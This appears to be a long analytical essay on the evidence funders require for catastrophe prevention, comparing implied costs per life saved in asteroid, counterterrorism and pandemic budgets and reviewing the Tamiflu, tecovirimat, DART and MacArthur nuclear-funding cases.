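Donors care where their own money goes, which is different from caring whether it works. They dislike paying for a charity's *overhead*, the cost of administration and fundraising. *Avoiding Overhead Aversion in Charity* (2014), by Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy, reports an experiment with 40,000 potential donors. The researchers told some people that an earlier gift had already covered the overhead, so their whole donation would go to the programme. They told others about an earlier gift without linking it to overhead. The first group was 80% more likely to give than the second.

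A charity with the same donations and expenses does the same amount of good no matter which donations its accountants assign to which expenses. Donors wanted to be able to trace their own money to the programme, but they didn't ask for evidence that the programme changed anything. Even Rita's story can't establish that a donor's money made a difference, because she might have found a loan elsewhere.

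Donors in general therefore seem unlikely to be the source of the demand for randomized trials. The warm-glow givers in Karlan and Wood's experiment responded to Rita's story, and the people in the overhead experiment wanted low overhead. A randomized trial of bednets doesn't identify a particular child who would have died without one, nor does it show that a charity's overhead is low.

Professional evaluators have their own reasons to want trials. GiveWell advises strangers who can't visit the programmes and may suspect it of favouritism, and a published trial gives them something to check. Trials also let an evaluator compare a hundred charities on roughly the same terms. GiveWell's standard looks much more like a reaction against ordinary donors' habits than a product of them. In its early years it gave almost no weight to stories about individual beneficiaries, which small donors had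 responded to in Freedom from Hunger's letters.

Evaluators probably influence who their donors are, too. An evaluator that publishes trials will attract people who like trials, as the larger donors in Karlan and Wood's experiment apparently did, and those people may leave if it starts to recommend guesswork. These experiments can't show how much of an evaluator's standard of evidence comes from its staff and how much from its donors. GiveWell's move into pesticide policy in 2019 suggests that staff have some freedom to set that standard.

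A charity that works on engineered pandemics has a harder time persuading both kinds of donor. It has no trial results to show the few who would read them. Even if its work succeeds, it can't tell the story of someone like Rita, because nobody can name the people who would otherwise have fallen ill. Better evidence on pandemic prevention might win over an evaluator, but Karlan and Wood's results give little reason to think it would bring in many small gifts.

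## What government budgets imply about the value of a life

If governments were simply careless with money for unproven prevention, their budgets ought to show it. Economists can check by dividing a programme's cost by the number of deaths they expect it to prevent:

implied value of a life = cost ÷ (people protected × cut in each person's risk of death)

They then compare the answer with the value of a statistical life that agencies use elsewhere. Suppose a state spends $20 million on a flood barrier that lowers the chance of drowning by 1 in 100,000 for each of 200,000 residents. The barrier prevents two deaths in expectation, at $10 million each, which is about what a federal agency would consider reasonable. If the same barrier cost $200 million, each life saved would cost $100 million, and the state could almost certainly save more people by spending the money elsewhere. If it cost $2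 million, it would be a bargain, and the state would probably have neglected other protection worth buying.

### Asteroids

Chevalier did this sum for asteroid defence, to see whether Americans really spend on extinction risks what Jones's model says they should. It has four steps:

1. An asteroid that could bring down civilisation hits the Earth about once in 700,000 years, and one that could cause mass deaths in a single region about once in 20,000 years. The US covers 2% of the Earth's surface, so its yearly risk is 1/700,000 plus 2% of 1/20,000, or about 2.4 in a million.
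2. She guesses that NASA's work since 2015 has halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a cut of 0.000012.
3. Across 340 million Americans, the cut saves about 4,000 lives in expectation.
4. The programme cost at most $3 billion, so each life cost about $0.75 million.

She takes her benchmark of $7.5 million from Jones. On these figures, Congress has bought protection from asteroids for a tenth of what it should be willing to pay.

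Chevalier overstates the programme's benefit by treating any mass-casualty asteroid that lands in the US as if it would kill all 340 million Americans. If it killed one million, the programme would save about 2,400 lives at $1.2 million each, which is still cheap. The result depends far more on the second step's assumption that NASA halved the risk, which she calls a back-of-the-envelope guess. If NASA had cut the risk by only 5%, each life saved would have cost about $7.5 million and the budget would look about right. However, she also understates the benefit by counting only ten years of a reduction that she thinks is permanent.

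Chevalier gives three reasons why the true figure might be higher than $0.75 million. One is that Congress has to keep paying for surveillance. Another is that NASA's 2022 deflection test may have gone better than anyone could have forecast, so lawmakers may have expected less safety for the money than they got. The third is that she assumes *constant returns to scale*, meaning that every $1 billion reduces risk by the same amount. If instead the first $1 billion prevented 3,000 deaths, the second 950 and the third 130, the average cost per life saved would still be about $0.75 million. But the last $1 billion would have cost $7.7 million per life saved, and Congress would have been right to stop there. Even with these adjustments, Chevalier thinks the spending is probably too low.

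Public opposition can't be the reason, because in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence top priority among NASA's tasks and only 9% thought the agency shouldn't do it. She suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Alternatively, they may be willing to pay a great deal to avoid it but find such small probabilities hard to judge, so they never press Congress for more funding. The second explanation fits the survey better, although ranking asteroid defence high among NASA's tasks isn't the same as asking for a bigger budget.

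Chevalier left foreigners out of her calculation and still found a shortfall, which weakens the case that free-riding between countries explains it. Europe falls short by a similar margin, because both its spending per person and estimates of the value of a statistical life there are about half as large as in the US. Her generous estimate of European spending is $193 million a year.

An impartial donor would count deaths in every country. If the largest kind of asteroid would kill all 8 billion people, halving the risk of such an impact for ten years would save about 57,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $50,000 each. Congress should be very willing to pay that price, but it is ten times what the donor would pay to save someone from malaria.

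### Homeland security after 2001

Counterterrorism gives nearly the opposite result. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) report that by 2009 American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Federal agencies accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and states and cities for $10 billion. The total excludes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, private security and the time passengers lose at airports.

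Going by past attacks, an American has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of being killed by a terrorist each year, or roughly 90 deaths a year nationwide. If the extra spending prevented another 90, each life saved cost more than $800 million. The measures may also have caused deaths, since Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays lead enough travellers to drive instead of fly to add 500 road deaths each year.

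The $800 million isn't quite fair, because security spending also protects buildings and businesses. Of the roughly $200 billion in losses from September 11, loss of life made up only about $20 billion. Mueller and Stewart therefore relied on break-even analysis and counted damage of every kind. They assumed that older security measures and a more alert public removed half the risk of terrorism, and that the new spending removed another 45%. The number of attacks that would justify the spending is then

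attacks a year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

For attacks that each do $100 million of damage, the answer is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 a year. Mueller and Stewart present this as the number that the new spending would have to prevent, which overstates their case. The formula gives the attacks that would succeed if none of the security existed, and the new spending has to stop only 45% of them, or 750. (At $100 million each, 750 attacks do $75 billion of damage, exactly what the spending costs.)

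| Damage per attack | Successful attacks without security | Attacks the new spending must stop |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year | 75 a year |
| $5 billion (a high estimate for the London bombings of 2005) | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion (September 11) | 5 every 6 years | 3 every 8 years |
| $5 trillion (a nuclear bomb in central New York) | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

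Mueller and Stewart drew this distinction clearly in a later article, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014). They also raised their estimate of the cost of a car bomb in Times Square from about $100 million to $500 million, after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing closed businesses and kept visitors away for days. At $500 million per attack, the new spending would have to stop 150 attacks a year to justify its cost.

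The public record contains nothing like that number. Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases in the twelve years after 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the US, killing 19 Americans in total. If the new spending had prevented $500 million of damage in each case, it would have saved about $2.3 billion a year, or three cents for each dollar spent.

Defenders of the spending can reply that the record is short because the spending worked, and that nobody can count the plots people gave up before they started. Mueller and Stewart answer that there were also few plots in the months and years just after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place. A determined bomber who can't get into an airport can attack a crowded street instead. Mueller and Stewart doubt that officials have stopped many large plots in secret, since police usually publicise their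 successes. When Dana Priest, a reporter at the *Washington Post*, asked officials for even general descriptions of such plots, they gave her none.

The quiet years are good evidence that attackers weren't being deterred by scanners and barriers that didn't yet exist. They are weaker evidence that nothing else deterred attackers, because the invasion of Afghanistan began within a month of the 2001 attacks, and the $75 billion excludes its cost. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) also cautions that analysts don't agree on what success in counterterrorism means, and that without credible responses the risk of another catastrophic attack could become unacceptable. That risk is a good argument for having a counterterrorism programme, but the US was already spending about $25 billion a year on one before 2001, and Mueller and Stewart questioned only the increase.

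The other reply is that the next attack could be much worse than those on record. Clauset and Woodard, in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), found that the number of deaths in terrorist attacks has a fat tail, and that September 11 was not a statistical outlier. Using data on attacks worldwide since 1968, they estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack that deadly in that period. Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the statistical model and the assumed frequency of attacks, as *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) pointed out.

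Even the 94% chance of at least one large attack in a decade would not justify the new spending if every such attack did as much damage as September 11. If attacks come at random, that chance implies an average of about three a decade worldwide. To be justified, the spending would have to prevent nearly four a decade in the US alone.

Only an attack on the scale of a nuclear bomb would change this conclusion. An official who thought the new spending would stop a nuclear bombing every 67 years could defend all $75 billion. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone worried about this should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, and that most of the increase went on guarding against much smaller attacks. This seems right, but it also limits what their total can show, because a budget that is wasteful overall may include a few very good programmes.

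Mueller and Stewart found some measures that might be worth their cost. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, which would pay for itself if it stopped six attacks like the Boston bombing each year, or one like September 11 every 60 years or so. They thought some people would find this plausible. Hardened cockpit doors also looked worth their cost. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism effort, but Mueller and Stewart judged that they reduced the risk by a negligible amount.

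### Pandemics

Pandemic preparedness looks more like asteroid defence. Shulman and Thornley valued reducing the yearly risk of another pandemic like COVID-19 by 0.2 percentage points at up to $32 billion a year. That figure assumes a loss of $16 trillion from such a pandemic, which may be too low because it relied on an October 2020 projection of 625,000 American deaths. The confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million.

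Current spending is much smaller. The main federal budget for medical emergencies belongs to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department. The 2026 operating plan from ASPR (2026) includes:

- $1.05 billion for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies develop vaccines, drugs and tests;
- $850 million for Project BioShield, which pays for treatments against biological, chemical and nuclear threats;
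- $1 billion for the Strategic National Stockpile;
- $308 million for pandemic influenza;
- $485 million for operations and emergency response.

These come to about $3.7 billion. Congress also provided $616 million for global health security in 2026, according to KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 National Security, Department of State* (2026). That brings the total to about $4.3 billion. The count is rough because it omits research at the National Institutes of Health and includes antidotes for nerve gas and radiation that would be no use in a pandemic.

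A budget of $4.3 billion pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of another pandemic like COVID-19 by 0.027 percentage points, which is less than a thirtieth of the historical rate of about 1%. Vaccine development, drug stockpiles and surveillance together very likely reduce the chance by at least that much.

The gap between $4.3 billion and $32 billion doesn't prove that Congress should spend the difference, because nobody has shown that the extra money would buy the extra 0.2 points. But even a small cut in risk would justify a larger budget. The Biden administration's 2023 budget asked for $88.2 billion over five years, or about $17.6 billion a year, mostly for the sort of measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend. That spending would be worth it if it cut the risk by 0.11 points.

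The committee that coordinates federal agencies' work on medical emergencies has since put the additional need at $66.9 billion through 2031, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026). CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported that BARDA would get $33.2 billion over three years, compared with $5.3 billion if funding stayed at its 2026 level. (That $5.3 billion must include more than BARDA's own budget line, which would total $3.2 billion over three years.) In the multi-year budget itself, ASPR (2026) acknowledged that funding for the stockpile had not kept pace with the cost of what it should hold. Agencies want larger budgets, so their figures are better evidence of what they could spend than of what the spending would achieve.

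Neither the president nor the House has proposed anything on this scale for 2027. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would cut $396 million from BARDA, $125 million from BioShield and $62 million from the stockpile, while adding $317 million to a budget line for pandemic preparedness and biodefence. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported in *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC* that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would increase funding for BioShield and the stockpile but cut $237 million from hospital preparedness, leaving ASPR with $44 million less overall.

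After a terrorist attack that did $200 billion of damage, American governments raised their yearly security spending by more than a third of that amount. COVID-19 did $16 trillion of damage, but the federal government spends only about 0.03% of that amount each year to prepare for the next pandemic. People still remembered COVID-19 clearly, so a vivid disaster is evidently not enough to produce a large budget.

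### Weak evidence with large and small budgets

The Department of Homeland Security required very little evidence for its spending in the years when its budget was growing fastest. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the department's risk analysis methods at Congress's request. It found the analysis of natural disasters "near state of the art" but found no terrorism risk analysis good enough to support the department's decisions.

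Some of the department's methods were plainly wrong. It often scored possible targets by giving up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then adding the two numbers. A target with no chance of being attacked could therefore score 80 and rank above one that scored 50 and 20. Multiplying the numbers would have given the first target a zero and ranked it last. The department also began to install full-body scanners, at $1.2 billion a year, apparently without the cost-benefit study that government auditors had called important. When the auditors asked for a study of whether to scan every US-bound shipping container, the department replied that a study would burden its resources.

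Officials could have made some estimate of the likelihood of attack, because insurers were making one. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, so insurers were behaving as if such a property had less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of destruction in a year. The government had agreed to share the largest losses, which would have lowered the premium, but probably not by enough to justify the budget.

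Congress has no proof that the asteroid programme ever prevented a disaster either, and it gives that programme about $300 million a year. Drugs for the stockpile have to pass the FDA's much stricter test, but the stockpile is short of money. So a low evidence bar doesn't lead to a generous budget, and programmes don't seem to get more money for meeting a high one. The size of the danger doesn't determine spending on its own. Mueller and Stewart observed that Britain seemed to face a greater threat from domestic terrorism than the US did, yet spent proportionally less than half as much.

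### How much depends on the guesses

The values implied by ordinary regulation are just as erratic. A Cato Institute table, which Stewart adapted from work by the economist Kip Viscusi, lists the cost per life saved of several dozen US rules. A 1970 rule on electrical equipment in coal mines cost $15.8 million per life saved, the 1989 asbestos ban $187 million, and a 1991 limit on two weedkillers in drinking water $156 billion.

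The $156 billion figure is the rule's cost divided by the number of deaths analysts expected it to prevent. It is so large because that number was close to zero, not because any government spent $156 billion to save one person. If the analysts had expected the rule to prevent 0.01 deaths when it would actually prevent 0.1, the figure would be ten times too high. Estimates for catastrophe programmes have the same problem, because the expected number of deaths prevented comes from multiplying a tiny probability that nobody can measure well by the programme's effect on it, which nobody can measure at all.

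For the largest disasters, an analyst may not be able to determine an expected number of deaths. Suppose that disasters that kill 1,000 people come once a decade, those that kill 10,000 once a century, and those that kill 100,000 once in a thousand years. Each size adds 100 expected deaths a year, so the total depends on the largest disaster the analyst includes. The Richmond Fed's *Dealing with Disasters* explains the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that cost-benefit analysis breaks down in such cases, and that it could be right to spend any amount to avert a true catastrophe. A country can't lose more than its whole population, so the total has a limit. But most of the expected deaths may still come from events that have never happened, and White (2013), in a reply to Clauset and Woodard, doubted that anyone should predict rare events from history alone.

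The conclusions about the three budgets would hold under errors of different sizes. The conclusion that the US overspent on homeland security holds unless the new measures prevented more than 30 times the damage that all 54 known plots would have done at $500 million each. The conclusion that it underspends on asteroids fails if Chevalier's guess about NASA's effect is ten times too high. The present pandemic budget is worth having even if it achieves only a seventh of the cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley think easily achievable. The case for a much larger pandemic budget depends on what the next $10 billion would achieve, which can't be learned from a budget record.

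## Cases in which stronger evidence came after the decision

Funders sometimes learn, years after paying, whether part of a prevention plan works. Nobody can run a trial of a whole plan, because that would take a series of catastrophes, but researchers can often test its steps one at a time. A stockpiled drug saves lives in a pandemic only if it reaches patients, they take it early enough and it keeps them alive. If the chances of those are 80%, 50% and 60%, the plan works 24% of the time. A trial in an ordinary winter can't show when the next pandemic will come, but it might show that the drug's chance of keeping patients alive is 10% rather than 60%, in which case the plan works only 4% of the time.

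### Tamiflu

In the early 2000s a bird flu that occasionally infected people made health officials fear a pandemic. In February 2005 the British health secretary agreed to stockpile enough of Roche's antiviral drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) for a quarter of the population. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending for Parliament, reported in *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013) that the Department of Health thought the matter too urgent to write a business case. The department relied mainly on 2004 advice from the World Health Organization that antivirals could reduce complications, hospital admissions and possibly deaths.

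The trials behind that advice covered ordinary seasonal flu. They provided good evidence that the drug shortens the illness by about a day but little about its effect on deaths, because hardly anyone in them became dangerously ill. Roche had pooled its trials to get a larger sample, and regulators disagreed about the result. The FDA didn't consider the fall in complications statistically significant, while the European Medicines Agency included it in its assessment of the drug.

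The department wrote a business case in 2008, when it wanted enough antivirals for 80% of the population. The Cabinet Office had reviewed the science the year before and found no published evidence that antivirals reduce deaths, and very little that they reduce complications or hospital admissions. The government's scientific advisers nevertheless recommended assuming a 40–50% cut in both admissions and deaths. Their evidence on deaths was an unpublished analysis of claims to an American insurer, from a 2005 conference in Malta. On that assumption, a package of antivirals, antibiotics and vaccines had a net benefit of £10.5 billion to £32.4 billion a year if the worst sort of pandemic came, depending on how often pandemics happen. HM Treasury approved the business case in December 2008.

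Over seven years the department spent £424 million on Tamiflu and £136 million on Relenza, a similar drug that it bought in case a virus became resistant to Tamiflu. Patients used 2.4 million of the nearly 40 million units of Tamiflu, mostly during the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10. The department wrote off another 10 million units, including £74 million worth that it couldn't use because the health service had no proper record of how it had stored the drug.

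A rough break-even analysis shows that whether the stockpile was good value depends almost entirely on how much serious illness Tamiflu prevents. The £560 million can be treated as one purchase that lasts five years, Tamiflu's original shelf life. The department assumed a pandemic every 33 years, so the chance of one in that time is about 14%. If a pandemic would make 15 million people ill and kill 100,000, and preventing a death is worth £2 million, the stockpile pays for itself by preventing 2% of the deaths. If it prevents none and only shortens each illness by 0.7 days, it costs about £370 for each day of illness avoided, far more than most British workers earned in a day.

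The low figure of 2% helps explain why the National Audit Office concluded that a stockpile was probably justified even on cautious assumptions. But the department had bought the drug for an effect that nobody had demonstrated, and the benefit shown in trials wasn't worth the money.

Better evidence on Tamiflu came from trials that Roche had mostly finished long before. In 2006 the Cochrane Collaboration, a non-profit network that reviews medical research, had judged the drug effective. In 2009 it was asked about its use of a pooled analysis, sponsored by Roche, in which eight of the ten trials were unpublished. Cochrane withdrew its latest review and began a long public dispute with Roche over the data. In April 2013 Roche agreed to release its full trial reports.

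A year later, Cochrane published a new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), which drew on 107 full reports on Tamiflu and Relenza. Twenty of the trials, with 9,623 participants, were of Tamiflu, according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. *Neuraminidase Inhibitor Therapy of Influenza Virus Infections* reported that adults who took Tamiflu began to feel better after 6.3 days instead of 7. According to the title of one commentary listed by Oxford's CEBM, the two drugs "do not reduce hospitalisation or serious complications of influenza".

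I think that title is a bit too strong. If 10 in every 1,000 flu patients would normally go to hospital and Tamiflu cut this to 6, the trials would have missed the difference about 40% of the time, even if all 9,623 participants had been flu patients and half had taken a placebo. The review removed the evidence for a large benefit but didn't prove that there was no benefit. Roche called the reviewers' methods unclear and inappropriate, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also disagreed with their conclusions.

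Defenders of the stockpile also had observational evidence. The department's 2013 review looked at studies from the swine flu pandemic that compared treated and untreated patients. Among people already in hospital, early treatment was associated with fewer deaths. Unlike the trials, these studies covered the patients and the virus the stockpile was meant for. But patients who get a drug early have often reached hospital early too, so they also get oxygen and nursing sooner, and the studies can't show how much of the difference was due to Tamiflu.

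In January 2014 the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found no consensus on how well Tamiflu works, although the government ranked pandemic flu first on its list of civil emergencies, ahead of a major terrorist attack (committee summary, *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works*). Richard Bacon, a member of the committee, said the size of the stockpile rested "on judgment rather than on evidence" (South China Morning Post, *British MPs criticise millions spent stockpiling Tamiflu*).

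Britain could have had much of this evidence sooner. Roche had completed the ten trials in its pooled analysis by 2003, and the department could have made its first order conditional on Roche releasing the full reports to independent reviewers such as Cochrane. It could also have paid for a larger trial. At the hospital rates above, a trial of about 16,000 flu patients would have had an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. At £2,000 a patient, it would have cost £32 million, less than a tenth of what Tamiflu cost. The trial could have run during the three winters between the first purchases in 2006 and the big orders of 2009.

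Buying the first batch quickly, with a possible pandemic on the way, seems reasonable to me. The expansion is harder to defend. By then officials knew how thin the evidence was, and their own model showed that going from 25% to 50% coverage would add little if doctors treated the most vulnerable people first. (The department doubted that doctors would manage to do that, which is a fair reason to want more of a drug that works.)

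### Tecovirimat

No one has caught smallpox naturally since the 1970s, so a new drug for it can't be tested on patients. The FDA approved tecovirimat against smallpox in 2018 under its Animal Rule, based on survival in infected animals and safety in healthy people. According to ContagionLive (2024), the drug was originally stockpiled for smallpox preparedness.

In 2022, mpox, a milder disease than smallpox caused by a virus from the same family, spread around the world. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Does Tecovirimat Treat Mpox* explains that tecovirimat attacks a protein these viruses share and need to form the particles that leave an infected cell. Researchers therefore had good reason to expect the drug to help, and for the first time they had plenty of patients to test it on.

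The PALM007 trial ran in the Democratic Republic of Congo from October 2022 to July 2024. Researchers randomly assigned 597 patients with clade I mpox, one of the two main types of the virus, to the drug tecovirimat or a placebo. The typical patient's sores healed after 7 days on the drug and 8 days on the placebo, according to a summary by epocrates. The healing rate was 13% higher with the drug, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 31% higher, so the difference could easily have been chance. *Tecovirimat for Clade I MPXV Infection in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, the trial's published report, concluded that the drug did not shorten the time to healing.

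The other trial, STOMP, enrolled people in several countries from September 2022 to October 2024 and concentrated on clade II, the type behind the 2022 outbreak. For 14 days, 275 people received tecovirimat and 137 received a placebo (CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*). Sores healed in an estimated 83% of people given the drug and 84% of those given the placebo. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox*, the report of STOMP, also found that the drug did no better than the placebo on pain or on how fast the virus disappeared.

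PALM007 also shows why the observational studies of Tamiflu deserve some suspicion. Only 1.7% of its patients died, compared with 4.6% of reported mpox cases in the country in 2023. Everyone in the trial, including those on the placebo, received supportive care, and people who join a trial may be less ill than other patients. If doctors had given everyone tecovirimat and compared the deaths with the national rate, they would probably have credited the drug with saving lives.

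These results apply only partly to smallpox. Smallpox killed about 30% of the unvaccinated people who caught it, whereas most people with mpox recover without any drug, so the trials had little chance of showing that tecovirimat saves lives. They measured how fast sores heal, while the animal studies measured survival. Patients also joined the trials after their sores had appeared, by which time the virus had spread through the body. In a smallpox attack, doctors might treat people within days of exposure. 2 Minute Medicine's *Smallpox therapy tecovirimat not efficacious in treating clade II mpox* also points out that STOMP did not test higher doses or compare the drug with a placebo in people with weakened immune systems.

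The FDA relied heavily on monkeys infected with viruses related to mpox, according to Medical Dialogues' *Study Observed No Clear Benefit of Tecovirimat in Clade II Mpox Patients*. Anyone who accepted those monkey studies as evidence about smallpox in people must still give some weight to trials in people infected with a related virus.

Suppose an official had thought it roughly 70% likely that tecovirimat works against smallpox. She now estimates that two disappointing mpox trials had a 40% chance of happening if it does work and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Her estimate that the drug works should fall to about 50%. To justify buying the stockpile, a working drug would now have to be worth at least twice the price, up from 1.4 times before the trials. That may well still be true of a drug against smallpox, particularly if there are few others.

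Someone could probably have run such a trial before 2018. Doctors first identified mpox in a person in Congo in 1970, and the disease has circulated in central Africa ever since. There were fewer cases in earlier years, so the trial would have taken longer than PALM007's 21 months. The Animal Rule requires a study in patients only once an emergency makes one possible, so nobody has much reason to look for a related disease to study before then. The US government helped pay for PALM007 once the outbreak came, even though the result might embarrass it.

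### NASA's deflection test

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) hit a small asteroid called Dimorphos in September 2022. Dimorphos is about 160 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos. It was no danger to the Earth.

The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos from 11 hours and 55 minutes to about 11 hours and 23 minutes. That change of 32 minutes, which later measurements raised to about 33, far exceeded the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. The main uncertainty had been how the asteroid would respond, because rock that flies off the surface pushes the asteroid the other way, and how much flies off depends on what the asteroid is made of. On Dimorphos, this recoil contributed more to the change than the push from the spacecraft itself.

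NASA didn't need a control group to show that its impact had shortened the asteroid's orbit by half an hour, because nothing else could have done so that week. With flu, some patients get better in five days and some in nine whatever they take, so only a comparison of many patients can reveal an average difference of 0.7 days. A single experiment can provide strong evidence about preventing a catastrophe when the effect is large and the background is steady, which people who say such evidence is impossible sometimes forget. NASA also chose its target well, because telescopes can time a small asteroid's orbit around a larger one very precisely. An equally small push to a lone asteroid's path around the Sun would have taken much longer to measure.

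DART tested whether a spacecraft could hit a small asteroid and how far the collision would move it. It didn't test whether astronomers would find a dangerous asteroid in time, whether NASA could build and launch a spacecraft at short notice, or whether an asteroid made of different material would respond the same way. Chevalier thinks DART greatly raised the chance of a successful deflection. She thinks success might one day be close to certain with many years' warning, but probably isn't yet.

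Asteroid tracking had a small test in February 2025, when the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth reached 3%, before further observations all but ruled it out. This is how a tracking system should work. It might still be hard to prepare on the ground for a real impact, because astronomers may not know where an asteroid of that size will land until shortly before it hits.

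The European Space Agency launched a probe called Hera in 2024 to inspect what DART did to the asteroid Dimorphos, so Europe has paid to follow up an experiment that succeeded. Britain, by contrast, spent hundreds of millions of pounds on Tamiflu before Cochrane's reviewers could read all the full trial reports.

NASA could have tested asteroid deflection sooner. It crashed a probe into a comet in 2005, the same year Congress set the target for finding asteroids. But Congress gave the asteroid programme little money at first, and serious work on deflection began only in 2015. No large asteroid hit Earth in the meantime, as was very likely, but that doesn't excuse the delay. If the test had hardly changed the asteroid's orbit, NASA would have needed those years to develop another method.

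### MacArthur and nuclear weapons

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, left a field because it could not see its grants reaching their goal, which is nearly the opposite of stockpiling an unproven drug.

MacArthur had supported work on nuclear security since the 1980s, and in 2015 it made the subject one of its "Big Bets", time-limited programmes with very ambitious aims. This one aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur wanted a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030. The programme cost about $100 million, on top of $460 million over the previous three decades, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*.

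MacArthur hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to evaluate the work. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Challenges*, examined 228 grants to 88 organisations. They found that grantees had kept unofficial talks between rival countries going and had given officials workable proposals. Grantees had also contributed to decisions such as closing a plutonium plant in South Carolina and funding research on whether US submarines could run on uranium unsuitable for weapons.

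Gienapp and colleagues saw no clear "line of sight" from the results so far to the larger goals for 2025 and 2030. They called most of the progress "palliative", meaning that it slowed the decline. They thought the whole system was considerably weaker than when the bet began. The US had left several agreements, including the Iran nuclear deal and a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles.

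It is hard for any evaluator to show that a programme prevented something. The number of nuclear-armed countries did not rise during the programme, and the grantees may have helped with this, but the evaluators could not find a link to the grants.

MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to stop this funding, Kalionzes and Schlater (2023) recalled in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It spent a final $30 million and made its last payments at the end of 2023. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater gave MacArthur's reason in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, repeating the evaluators' phrase almost word for word. They wrote, "We did not see a line of sight to achieving our strategy's ambitious goals" in the time allowed.

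The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* asked why MacArthur's board, having concluded that it could not reach one goal, didn't choose another that it could. The association received $400,000 a year from MacArthur, a quarter of its budget. Tierney (2021), in *'A big blow'*, called the decision "misguided and short-sighted"; his organisation, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, was losing $335,000 a year out of about $1.2 million. Both organisations had an obvious interest in the grants continuing, but the association's question about the goal is still a good one.

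I don't think a demand for demonstrable progress can explain the whole decision. It explains why MacArthur ended the Big Bet, which was always going to have a midpoint review and an end date, but not why MacArthur left the field. Gienapp and colleagues had listed several openings for further work. The foundation described their report as one of several things its board considered, and warned readers not to treat it as a judgement on the nuclear field. The foundation also had a new president, who was reviewing its priorities, and its lead nuclear officer had left for another foundation. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* quotes Valerie Chang, who ran the programme, as saying that the data came from several sources, including grantees and outside experts. She also gave the missing line of sight as the reason.

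MacArthur also applied a much stricter standard than its spending required. The bet cost about $20 million a year, which could save 4,000 lives a year elsewhere at $5,000 each. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the grants would match that in expectation by cutting the yearly chance of one by 1 in 250,000. No evaluation could detect an effect that small or rule it out. Everyone would be able to see whether there was a treaty by 2030, but its absence wouldn't show whether the grants had reduced the risk by enough to be well worth the money or hadn't reduced it at all.

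Better evidence was possible for some steps of the plan. One step was to make members of Congress better informed about nuclear policy and more willing to act on it. A grantee with time to brief 50 congressional offices could have picked them at random from a list of 100, then compared them with the other 50 a year later on what the staff knew and which bills the members supported. This would have shown whether briefings change anything in Congress, though not whether Congress can prevent a war. MacArthur brought in ORS Impact in November 2017, three years after the first of these grants and too late to design the earliest ones this way.

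Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and later threatened to use nuclear weapons. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* acknowledged that the programme ended when nuclear risks were heightened. The war did not prove MacArthur wrong, because the board had doubted that its grants could reduce the danger and hadn't claimed that the danger was small. The grants did nothing to prevent the war, so the war is hardly evidence that they could reduce the danger.

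### Judging the decision and not the result

The governments that bought the drugs should also be judged by what they knew at the time. Suppose a government pays $100 million for a drug that has a 40% chance of working in a catastrophe and would be worth $1 billion if it did, after allowing for how unlikely the catastrophe is. The drug's expected value is $400 million, so buying it is a good decision. There is a 60% chance that a later trial will show the drug doesn't work, but the officials will still have been right to buy it. Decisions that turned out well should be judged the same way. DART would have been just as sensible an experiment if Dimorphos had barely moved.

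It is fairer to criticize a funder for ignoring what it already knew or passing up a cheap test. If a reliable trial of the drug costs $20 million, running it before the purchase raises the expected gain from $300 million to $340 million, because the government buys only when the drug works. But if waiting for the trial would lose a fifth of the benefit, say because the catastrophe may come first, the expected gain from testing first drops to $260 million and the government should buy at once.

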